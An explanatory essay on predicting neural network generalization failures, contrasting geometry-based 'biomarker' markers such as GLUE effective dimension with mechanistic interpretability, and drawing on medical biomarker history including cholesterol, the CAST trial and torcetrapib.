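# Predicting how neural networks will fail: biomarker-style measurements and circuit-level explanations

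## The two approaches and the terms needed to compare them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often millions or billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Nobody writes the rules it follows, so it can do well on new examples of the kind it was trained on and still behave badly on other kinds. Researchers call this a generalization failure, and they try to predict it in two main ways. One is to look for measurements of the whole network that correlate with later failure, much as doctors use cholesterol levels to predict heart disease. The other is to work out what the network's parts do and derive the failure from that.

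A classifier may rely on a cue that only happens to accompany the object it is meant to recognize. Researchers call the cue a shortcut and the accidental association a spurious correlation. In a standard example, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labeled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". The usual explanation is that the classifier relied on grass, which appears in most photographs of cows.

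A handful of photographs and a closed commercial service can't establish that explanation, but Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a classifier on animal pictures from fixed, motion-triggered cameras at ten places in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures taken at the same places on other days, and on pictures from nine new places. The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animals at familiar places and 41% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new places was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones, so the background probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

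Pictures from the familiar cameras are in-distribution (ID) data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data. Pictures from the unseen cameras are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning examples that differ from the training data in some stated way, which in this case is the location.

### Why good test scores don't settle the matter

The usual safeguard is to test a network on held-out ID data. This detects a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it is much less useful for distinguishing between networks that all pass.

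McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with nearly the same accuracy on ID data can differ widely on other data. They took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ID data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would score 50%.

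D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general phenomenon its name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out ID data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes as

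$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta \frac{S}{N} I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $D$ the average length of an infection, and $S/N$ the share of the population still susceptible. Early on, $S/N$ is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data reveal only that difference. Take $\beta = 0.8$ with $D = 2$ days, or $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ days. Both give growth of 0.3 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the epidemic peaks with about 8% of the population infected in one case and about 40% in the other.

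Image classifiers behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed that fixes the chance elements of training. In-distribution (ID) accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ID accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted photographs.

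D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a different kind of generalization failure, in which a skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any accurate network would have used it, and studying the data could have revealed the problem in advance. With underspecification, networks trained on the same data with the same procedure fail differently, so someone has to examine the particular network. Underspecification remains a problem. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much more evidence medical-imaging researchers need to claim that one model beats another once they account for the random seed.

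ID accuracy is still useful, because across varied models it often rises together with OOD accuracy, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, BiT, a larger network with much more training data, beat ResNet-50 on both ordinary photographs (86.2%) and pixelated ones (55.5%). But *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break or even reverse this pattern. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found separate trend lines for two families of image models, and no linear relation on one collection of photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. ID accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to tell a strong network from a weak one, but a poor way to choose among networks with nearly equal scores.

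### "Out of distribution" covers several different things

The experiments that bear on the two approaches use at least five kinds of shift:

- New classes. A network learns to tell ten sorts of object apart, and the test asks about objects of other sorts. The original network has no outputs for them, so researchers must train a new final classifier on top of it.
- Corrupted inputs. The classes stay the same but the pictures get worse. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies noise, blur, pixelation and other damage at five levels of severity.
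- Reworded or altered prompts. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a language model whether an item's price fell within a given range, then replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The right answer does not change. The model's accuracy drops anyway.
- Inputs on which two learned rules disagree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string fitted both of two rules or neither: "equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" and "properly nested". The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule, so a network's answer to it reveals which rule the network follows.
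- Further training. Here the network itself changes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made every model tested more willing to produce harmful answers. In the most variable case the harmfulness score came out anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the random seed.

Success on one kind of OOD data is weak evidence about another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the sentence-implication task and tracked their accuracy on seven OOD test sets during training. They subtracted the accuracy predicted from ID performance and compared the remainders between test sets. Some remainders rose and fell together, while others moved in opposite directions, and the same pair of test sets could show either pattern depending on the model. One model scored 86.0% on one OOD set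 and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. These results all come from a single task. If they vary this much across its test sets, there is little reason to expect a result about pixelated photographs to carry over to reworded prompts.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that forecast accuracy on shifted data, found that current methods fail when the test data contain groups shaped by a strong spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass. The failure did not appear on groups without such a correlation.

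### Top-down: from a measurement to a forecast

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the top-down approach in three steps. Researchers first choose candidate measurements. Next, they train many networks and check which measurements correlate with OOD performance. Finally, they use those measurements to predict the behaviour of networks that were not used in the selection.

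Each candidate is a marker, a single number computed from a network's weights $\theta$ and, usually, an ID data set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ID}}$. ID accuracy is one such marker. A prognostic marker forecasts a future failure rather than detecting one already present. Computing it requires no OOD data, although the researchers needed many OOD results to discover that it works.

Most of the markers that Chou and colleagues tried are computed from feature vectors. A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the list for one input is that input's feature vector at that layer. In ResNet-18, a small image network, the layer just before the final decision turns each photograph into 512 numbers, or a point in 512-dimensional space. The points for all the cow photographs form a cloud, called the object manifold for "cow". A marker might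 measure how widely the cloud spreads.

Chou and colleagues measure performance on new classes with a linear probe. They freeze the network, feed it pictures of the new classes, and train a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in each feature vector. If the probe separates tractors from lamps, the frozen features contain the information needed to tell them apart. "Failure" here means that the new classifier does badly on the frozen features, not that the original network gave a wrong answer.

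Researchers usually measure the link between marker and outcome with a correlation coefficient, Pearson's $r$, which runs from $-1$ (one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Suppose four networks have marker values of 8, 9, 10 and 11 and OOD accuracies of 60%, 64%, 63% and 69%. Then $r$ is about 0.90, even though the second network is more accurate than the third. A correlation this high could easily arise by chance with only four networks, so this approach needs many. Even a reliable correlation does not show whether changing the marker would change the outcome.

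### Bottom-up: from a mechanism to a forecast

Mechanistic reverse-engineering starts from something the network does. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into components, forming hypotheses about what they do, and testing those hypotheses. Predicting a failure requires the further step of using the tested explanation to identify an input on which the network is expected to fail.

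A language model might complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates a list of activations for every token. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. At the token "is", a head might give most of its weight to "France" and copy information about the country from that token. If later components turn this information into the name of a city, the head and those components form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

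That is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they disable a component, for instance by setting the head's output to zero, and check whether the network still outputs "Paris". If it doesn't, the head mattered for this prompt, though its exact role remains unclear. The test can make a head look important when it isn't, because disabling a component can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. It can also miss a head that matters, because other components may compensate.

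Activation patching is more informative. Researchers run the model on "The capital of Italy is", record the head's output, and insert it into the run on France. If the answer changes to "Rome", the head's output carries the identity of the country. The country is then a causal variable, meaning an intermediate quantity inside the network that, when altered, changes the output as the explanation predicts. Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both ask for a city, so the experiment doesn't show how the model represents that the answer should be a city.

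Researchers can also use a linear probe to look for the country in the activations, but Sharkey and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

Heads and neurons are often awkward units because a single one can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network, is meant to find better units. It rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. For example, the activations at "France" might become strong "country" plus weaker "Europe". This loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

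Suppose the capital-city circuit passes every causal test, and the tests show that the head copies whichever country is nearest. We can then predict that the model will wrongly complete the new prompt "France, unlike Italy, has its capital in" with "Rome". Li and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers usually check their explanations by predicting the effect of an intervention, and rarely by predicting the output on a new input. An explanation can therefore predict interventions well even if no one has tested it on new inputs, where generalization failures occur.

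### Which network, which inputs, and what it does instead

"Predicting failure" can mean three things, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence of another.

Someone choosing between two trained networks wants to know which will do worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Chou and colleagues work on this question. Answering it means ranking networks, so a natural way to score a marker is by its correlation with OOD performance across many networks. But a marker that ranks every network perfectly could still not help predict which cow photographs the chosen network will misclassify.

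Someone who already runs a network wants to know which of its answers to distrust. Huang and colleagues study this for language models, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) studies it for image classifiers under several kinds of shift. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a warning score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say a network makes two errors, with warning scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and gives three correct answers, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on order, a score with an AUROC of 1 may not show whether the network will err on 2% of its inputs or on 40%. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) notes that measures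 of how far data have drifted can similarly rank individual examples well and still predict accuracy on a whole data set poorly.

The hardest question is what the network will do when it fails. The swapped sentences that McCoy and colleagues used show why this differs from predicting a low score. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so a copy of BERT that scored 0% was not guessing but giving the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it treated any sentence made of the same words as implied. Someone who knew that rule could predict each answer. In the bracket experiment of Li and colleagues, knowing the rule answers all three questions because there are only two possible answers and each rule determines the answer to every test string, conditions that few real tasks meet.

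## What medical biomarkers can and cannot predict

Chou and colleagues model their markers on medical biomarkers such as blood pressure and cholesterol, which doctors have used for decades, long enough to learn where they mislead. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to a treatment or exposure. How a patient feels, functions or survives is an outcome, not a biomarker. The glossary groups biomarkers by use into seven categories. The last column below gives the nearest equivalent of each for neural networks, which the glossary doesn't cover.

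| Category | Use in medicine | Medical example | Nearest equivalent for a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Estimating the chance of a disease in someone who seems healthy | High LDL cholesterol, for coronary disease | Forecasting failure in a network that has so far done well |
| Diagnostic | Detecting a disease already present | Sweat chloride, for cystic fibrosis | Detecting that a network already relies on a shortcut |
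| Prognostic | Estimating what will happen to someone already diagnosed | Rising prostate-specific antigen, for progression of prostate cancer | Forecasting how a known failure will develop |
| Predictive | Identifying who will react unusually well or badly to a treatment | A gene variant that signals severe skin reactions to the drug abacavir | Identifying networks that a certain kind of fine-tuning will damage |
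| Monitoring | Following a condition through repeated measurements | Clotting time in patients on warfarin | Following a score during training |
| Response | Showing that a treatment has had a biological effect | Lower blood pressure on a hypertension drug | Checking that retraining changed the intended property |
| Safety | Detecting or anticipating harm from a treatment | Liver enzymes, for drug-induced liver damage | Checking a fine-tuned network for side effects |

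The markers that Chou and colleagues call prognostic would count as risk biomarkers here, because the networks have not yet failed. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group acknowledges that medical researchers use "prognostic" inconsistently and that the boundary between risk and prognostic biomarkers can be unclear. Arteries begin to clog early in life, long before a doctor diagnoses heart disease. Similarly, a network that will fail on new data already has the weights that will cause the failure.

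One measurement can belong to several categories, and each use needs its own evidence. Mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes indicate a risk of breast cancer in healthy women, the chance of a second cancer in women who have had one, and the likely response to a drug for ovarian cancer. A biomarker is "predictive" in the narrow medical sense only if it indicates how a treatment will change a patient's outcome, and researchers usually need a control group to establish that. If networks with a high score do well after fine-tuning, for example, they might have done just as well without it, in which case the score wouldn't help researchers decide whether to fine-tune.

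### Cholesterol, the success story

*A Century of Cholesterol and Coronaries* (Goldstein and Brown, 2015) describes how cholesterol became a marker for heart disease. In the early 1950s two Boston cardiologists studied 100 people who had had heart attacks before the age of 40, and listed high blood cholesterol among the predisposing factors. The physiologist Ancel Keys then followed 16 groups of healthy men in seven countries for ten years. Across the groups, average cholesterol correlated with fatal coronary events at $r = 0.80$. In 1955 John Gofman separated the blood's cholesterol-carrying particles by density and found that heart-attack patients had more low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and less high-density lipoprotein (HDL) than other people.

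Keys's correlation is between group averages, and individuals are harder to predict. Goldstein and Brown write that unless someone's LDL is extraordinarily high or low, it is difficult to tell whether they will have a heart attack. A marker that correlates well with failure across many networks may be just as unreliable for predicting whether a particular network will fail.

None of these studies could show that lowering LDL would help. Part of the evidence for that came from research on the mechanism. In 1972 Goldstein and Brown began to study a rare inherited disease after meeting two children, aged six and eight, who had LDL levels eight times normal and repeated heart attacks. They found that the patients' cells could not take up LDL because they lacked a working receptor for it. In healthy people, receptors in the liver remove LDL from the blood. Statins block an enzyme that cells need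 to make cholesterol, so liver cells produce more receptors to take it from the blood, and LDL falls. If this explanation is right, statins should do nothing for patients with no working receptors, and later tests confirmed this. Researchers could use the mechanism to predict which patients the treatment would fail, which they could not have done from a correlation between LDL and heart attacks.

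US regulators approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered LDL, before anyone had shown that a statin prevented heart attacks. That evidence came in 1994, when a trial of simvastatin found fewer heart attacks and longer lives among middle-aged people at high risk. Ference, Ginsberg and colleagues (2017), in *Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, count more than 30 randomized trials of LDL-lowering treatments, with over 200,000 participants. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events fell in proportion to the reduction in LDL. They also draw on a natural experiment, since people inherit gene variants more or less at random and variants in over 50 genes lower LDL. For each unit of LDL lowered, these variants reduce coronary disease by about the same amount, although the genes work through different pathways, so the protection probably comes from the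 lower LDL itself.

Cholesterol is weaker support for relying on correlations alone than Chou and colleagues suggest in a footnote. They write that the lipid hypothesis linked cholesterol to heart disease well before researchers had mapped lipid pathways. This is partly right, since researchers discovered the LDL receptor in 1973, some twenty years after the risk-factor studies. But in 1913 a pathologist had already produced clogged arteries in rabbits by feeding them cholesterol, and Goldstein and Brown date the discovery of how the body makes cholesterol to 1950. Doctors used the marker before they fully understood it, but they had experimental evidence of a cause from early on.

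### When improving the marker harms the patient

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the real outcome in a trial. Regulators accept lower LDL as a surrogate for fewer heart attacks, so a company can get some drugs approved without waiting for data on heart attacks. Forecasting requires only that patients with worse values tend to have worse outcomes, but using a measurement as a surrogate also requires that treatments that improve the value improve the outcome.

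The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed how far apart these can be. After a heart attack, more than ten premature heartbeats an hour is a strong predictor of sudden death, so suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The researchers randomized only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the marker did improve. The abstract in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* gives the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

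| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which they were meant to prevent. The researchers did not know why. A damaged heart may produce both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, in which case removing the beats would not remove the danger. That would explain why the drugs didn't help, but to increase deaths they must also have done some other harm.

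The drug torcetrapib raised HDL, the cholesterol carrier that tends to be low in people who have heart attacks. That correlation was well established, though Goldstein and Brown note that HDL's causal role was still controversial after 40 years of study. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group, both desired changes. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than in the group on the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days, instead of the planned four and a half years.

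The drug also raised blood pressure, a plausible cause of the harm, but patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators also suspected a rise in the hormone aldosterone, or the drug's intended action itself, but could not determine the cause. The result is a problem even for LDL, which is about as well supported as any surrogate. Ference and colleagues expect lower LDL to help only if the treatment has no harmful side effects that outweigh the benefit.

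A marker can thus predict an outcome well even if changing the marker would not improve the outcome. The geometric markers of Chou and colleagues need only predict well to be useful for choosing between finished networks, but training networks to score better on them treats the markers as surrogates, and the original correlation is poor evidence that this will work. A trial could test it by training some networks with the change and others without it, then comparing their accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Such trials are much cheaper and safer with networks than with patients.

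### The serotonin example

In the same footnote, Chou and colleagues say that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a class of antidepressants, treated depression decades before anyone fully understood serotonin's role in mood. The serotonin hypothesis, that low activity of this brain chemical can cause depression, informed these drugs. *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) traces the hypothesis to the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen in 1967.

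The hypothesis is still disputed. In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) examined 17 studies, most of them reviews of earlier research. Two meta-analyses found no difference between depressed and healthy people in the spinal-fluid level of 5-HIAA, a substance the body makes from serotonin. The largest genetic study, of 115,257 people, found no link between depression and a variant of a gene that affects serotonin transport. Moncrieff and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent evidence that serotonin is associated with depression. They added that the effects of SSRIs don't prove the hypothesis, since the drugs might work in other ways, for example by blunting emotions or through an amplified placebo effect.

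Critics objected to both the review's methods and its conclusion. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* calls the review's selection of individual studies unclear and points to an omitted brain-imaging study that found an effect in people with major depression. *A leaky umbrella has little value* accuses the review of selective reporting, particularly of experiments on tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin. This criticism has some merit. The review's abstract reports that lowering tryptophan had no effect on mood in most healthy volunteers, but its table of results also includes 97 people who had recovered from depression and were taking no medication, and their mood fell sharply. However, results varied widely across the studies of this group, and earlier treatment may have altered how some of the patients reacted.

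The footnote's wording implies that researchers now understand serotonin's role, which is hard to accept given this dispute. Serotonin is also an odd example of a biomarker, because Coppen proposed it as part of a cause, and its levels don't reliably distinguish depressed people from healthy ones, let alone forecast who will become depressed. At most, SSRIs show that a treatment can be useful even if the theory behind it is incomplete or wrong, which is little evidence about whether markers can forecast failure.

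### How to validate a marker

Researchers first have to show that they can measure a biomarker reliably, a step the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls analytical validation. Blood pressure varies with posture, stress and where it is measured, so a single reading may not be enough to diagnose hypertension. A score computed from a network's feature vectors would have the same weakness if it changed noticeably depending on which photographs were used.

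Clinical validation then tests whether the marker indicates the outcome. Data from the studies that discovered it usually aren't enough, because researchers who try many candidates will find some that fit by luck. External validation means testing the marker on people whose data weren't used to discover it, preferably in other places. The strength of the association can change with the stage of the disease, the background treatment and the outcome. For networks, the corresponding test would use new architectures, training data and kinds of distribution shift.

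The accuracy of a test's warnings also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a test detects 90% of failures and correctly clears 90% of sound networks. If half of all networks fail, 90% of its warnings will be right. If only 1% fail, then among 1,000 networks the same test will flag nine of the ten that fail and 99 of the 990 that don't, so only about 8% of its warnings will be right.

A marker should also improve on what people already measure. Apolipoprotein B, a protein on LDL and similar particles, gives a direct count of the particles that clog arteries. But *Concordance‐discordance between apolipoprotein B and lipid biomarkers* explains that researchers have struggled to show that it adds anything, because it rises and falls so closely with LDL cholesterol. It is most useful when the two measures diverge, as they can in people with diabetes. A new marker for neural networks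 should likewise improve on in-distribution accuracy, which takes little effort to measure.

Finally, the evidence for a biomarker has to match its stated purpose, called its context of use. A biomarker that is good enough to choose high-risk patients for a trial may not be good enough to replace the trial's real outcome.

Early studies of a biomarker often find stronger associations than later ones. For example, a 2010 meta-analysis in the review by Moncrieff and colleagues found that, among white participants, people with two copies of one version of the serotonin-transport gene had 41% higher odds of depression than people with two copies of the other. A 2016 meta-analysis put the increase at 16% per copy, and the two largest studies, from 2018 and 2019, found no increase. In 2011, Ioannidis and Panagiotou examined 35 highly cited biomarker associations and reported that later meta-analyses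 found a smaller effect for 29 of them. It is therefore reasonable to partly discount a strong first correlation between a network marker and failure until other researchers have replicated it.

### Model Medicine

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) extends the comparison to medicine as a whole. He likens current interpretability research to early anatomy, which could show a doctor where the liver is but not how to recognize hepatitis. He proposes 15 subdisciplines, covering the description, classification, diagnosis and treatment of faults in AI models. He argues that doctors and engineers both have to look after complex systems whose internal states they can't observe directly. The parallel is looser than he suggests, because an engineer with access to a network can record every activation and rerun the network with one part changed.

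Only part of the programme exists. Jeong has built software called Neural MRI, which pairs five kinds of brain scan with interpretability techniques, and tried it in four case studies. He also offers a model, based on 60 controlled experiments, of how an AI system's weights and surroundings together shape its behaviour. He says that the index of model "temperament" has not been validated beyond initial cases, that three of the five layers of his diagnostic scheme are only concepts, and that the treatment framework is entirely theoretical. Four case studies are too few to establish how often a diagnosis or forecast would be right for a new network.

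## Geometric markers in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10

Cholesterol became a useful marker because researchers could compare it with later heart disease in many people. To find markers for neural networks, Chou and colleagues likewise needed many networks whose performance on new data they could check. Their method has three steps, which they call marker design, prognostic discovery and real-world application. For the first two, they used small image classifiers that each take one to three hours to train. They trained these on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and airplanes. In the third step, they applied the chosen markers to published networks trained on ImageNet.

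### Measuring the shape of a class

Some candidate markers need only the network's outputs. These include accuracy on the training and test pictures, and summaries of the logits, the network's raw scores for each class. Entropy, for example, is high when the network's confidence is spread across several classes. Other candidates are simple statistics of the feature vectors from the layer just before the final decision, such as the share of nonzero activations or the average distance between two vectors.

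Such averages reveal little about the shape of an object manifold, the cloud of feature vectors for one class. A cloud can be long in one direction and thin in all the others, or it can spread evenly in many directions. The participation ratio captures this difference. To compute it, researchers find the perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies independently and measure the variance $\lambda_i$ along each one. (These variances are the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix.) The ratio is then

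$$D_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

With variances of 4, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the sum of the squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but its effective dimension is 2 because one direction has most of the variance. If the three variances were equal, the ratio would be 3.

A cruder measure is the numerical rank, the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. The cloud above has a numerical rank of 3. The two measures can differ far more for other clouds. One with a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.2 in each of 200 others has a numerical rank of 201 but a participation ratio of just under 2. Earlier researchers had found that numerical rank and probe accuracy on new classes fall together from layer to layer within a single network. Chou and colleagues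 compared different networks, which is the comparison someone needs when choosing one.

They also included a measure of neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to bunch up around the class average, until a cat is represented almost exactly like any other cat. The measure, called NC1, compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\,\text{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

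Here $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within classes, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between class averages. The dagger marks a kind of inverse that ignores directions in which the class averages barely differ, and "tr" adds up the results over the remaining directions. Suppose there are two classes and only one direction matters, with a variance of 1 within classes and 4 between them. NC1 is then 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. If the variance within classes shrinks to 0.1, NC1 falls to 0.0125, so a small value means strong collapse.

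### How many dimensions it takes to separate two classes

None of these measures of shape accounts for which parts of a cloud matter for classification, so Chou and colleagues used a framework that does, Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE). Chou, Kim and colleagues developed GLUE in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations* (2024), mainly to analyze recordings from brains. They compare classes to ribbons in a storage box, where compact, thin ribbons are easier to pack and pick out.

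In the 512-dimensional feature space of ResNet-18, the images of cats and dogs form two clouds of points. A linear classifier can separate them if some flat boundary has all the cats on one side and all the dogs on the other. Both clouds can be projected onto a randomly chosen space with fewer dimensions, as a solid object casts a flat shadow on a wall. If that space has too few dimensions, the projected clouds usually overlap. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which they remain separable at least half the time. If four dimensions suffice in 30% of random projections and five suffice in 60%, then $N_{\text{crit}}$ is 5. A low value means that the classes are easy to tell apart, even from a small random part of the information.

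$N_{\text{crit}}$ can be calculated without trying all these projections. The procedure draws a random direction in feature space, then searches for the weighted combination of cat points and sign-reversed dog points that lies closest to that direction. The weighted average of the cat points in this combination is the cats' anchor point, and the dogs' anchor point is calculated the same way. Repeating this for many random directions produces a distribution of anchor points, concentrated in the parts of each cloud that matter most for drawing a boundary. The participation ratio, by contrast, gives every picture equal weight.

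Each class's anchor points have an average position, called the center, and individual anchor points deviate from it. From the centers and deviations GLUE derives three quantities, which combine as follows:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\left(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\right)}.$$

The effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary. The effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the size of that variation relative to the centers. The effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the network's compression of each class helps separate the classes.

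Suppose $P = 2$, $D_{\text{eff}} = 10$, $R_{\text{eff}} = 0.5$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}} = 0.8$. Since $1 + 0.5^{-2} = 5$, the critical dimension is (2 × 10)/(0.8 × 5) = 5. Halving the effective dimension to 5, with the other values unchanged, would halve the critical dimension to 2.5.

Utility is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose a network shrinks the radius of its classes from 0.5 to 0.25 without making them easier to separate, so $N_{\text{crit}}$ stays at 5 and $D_{\text{eff}}$ at 10. The term in brackets rises from 5 to 17, so utility must fall from 0.8 to about 0.24 to keep the two sides equal. As every class shrinks toward a single point, utility approaches zero.

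The equation always balances because of how GLUE defines its terms. Let $a$ be $N_{\text{crit}}$, let $b$ be the corresponding average computed from the deviations alone, and let $c$ be $b$ scaled down to allow for the length of the centers. Then $D_{\text{eff}} = b/P$, $R_{\text{eff}}^2 = c/(b-c)$ and $\Psi_{\text{eff}} = c/a$, and substituting these into the right-hand side gives $a$. In the first example above, $a = 5$, $b = 20$ and $c = 4$. The formula therefore divides separability into parts but makes no prediction about new data, so experiments must test whether any of the parts forecasts failure.

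### Training the networks

Chou and colleagues trained five main architectures from scratch: ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. Four values of each gave 16 combinations, and they ran every combination with three random seeds, for up to 48 networks per architecture. They did this with each of two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW, which turn errors into weight changes. To check whether size matters, they also trained two larger ResNets and two smaller VGGs with SGD.

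All the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training pictures and between 88% and 95% on the test pictures. The test scores span seven points, though Chou and colleagues describe them as nearly identical. The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained differed far less on in-distribution (ID) data. The wider spread here allows a fair test of ID accuracy as a marker.

The main out-of-distribution (OOD) test used CIFAR-100, whose pictures have the same format but show 100 other classes, such as apples and castles. The researchers wanted to predict how accurately a linear probe would classify these pictures. They repeated the test for ResNet-18 and VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR size. To compute the GLUE measures, they sampled 50 feature vectors from each CIFAR-10 class and analyzed the classes in pairs.

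### Which markers forecast accuracy on new classes

Chou and colleagues' poster for the paper gives the correlation between each marker and probe accuracy in 16 sets of networks. Ten sets pair each of the five main architectures with each of the two optimizers, four are the other sizes of ResNet and VGG, and two are the ImageNet tests. The table gives the lowest, median and highest of the 16 correlations for the most informative comparisons. A positive value means networks with a higher score on the marker did better on the new classes.

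| Marker, computed on CIFAR-10 test pictures | Lowest $r$ | Median $r$ | Highest $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Sparsity | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Neural collapse (NC1) | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
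| Confidence score (AUROC) | −0.79 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
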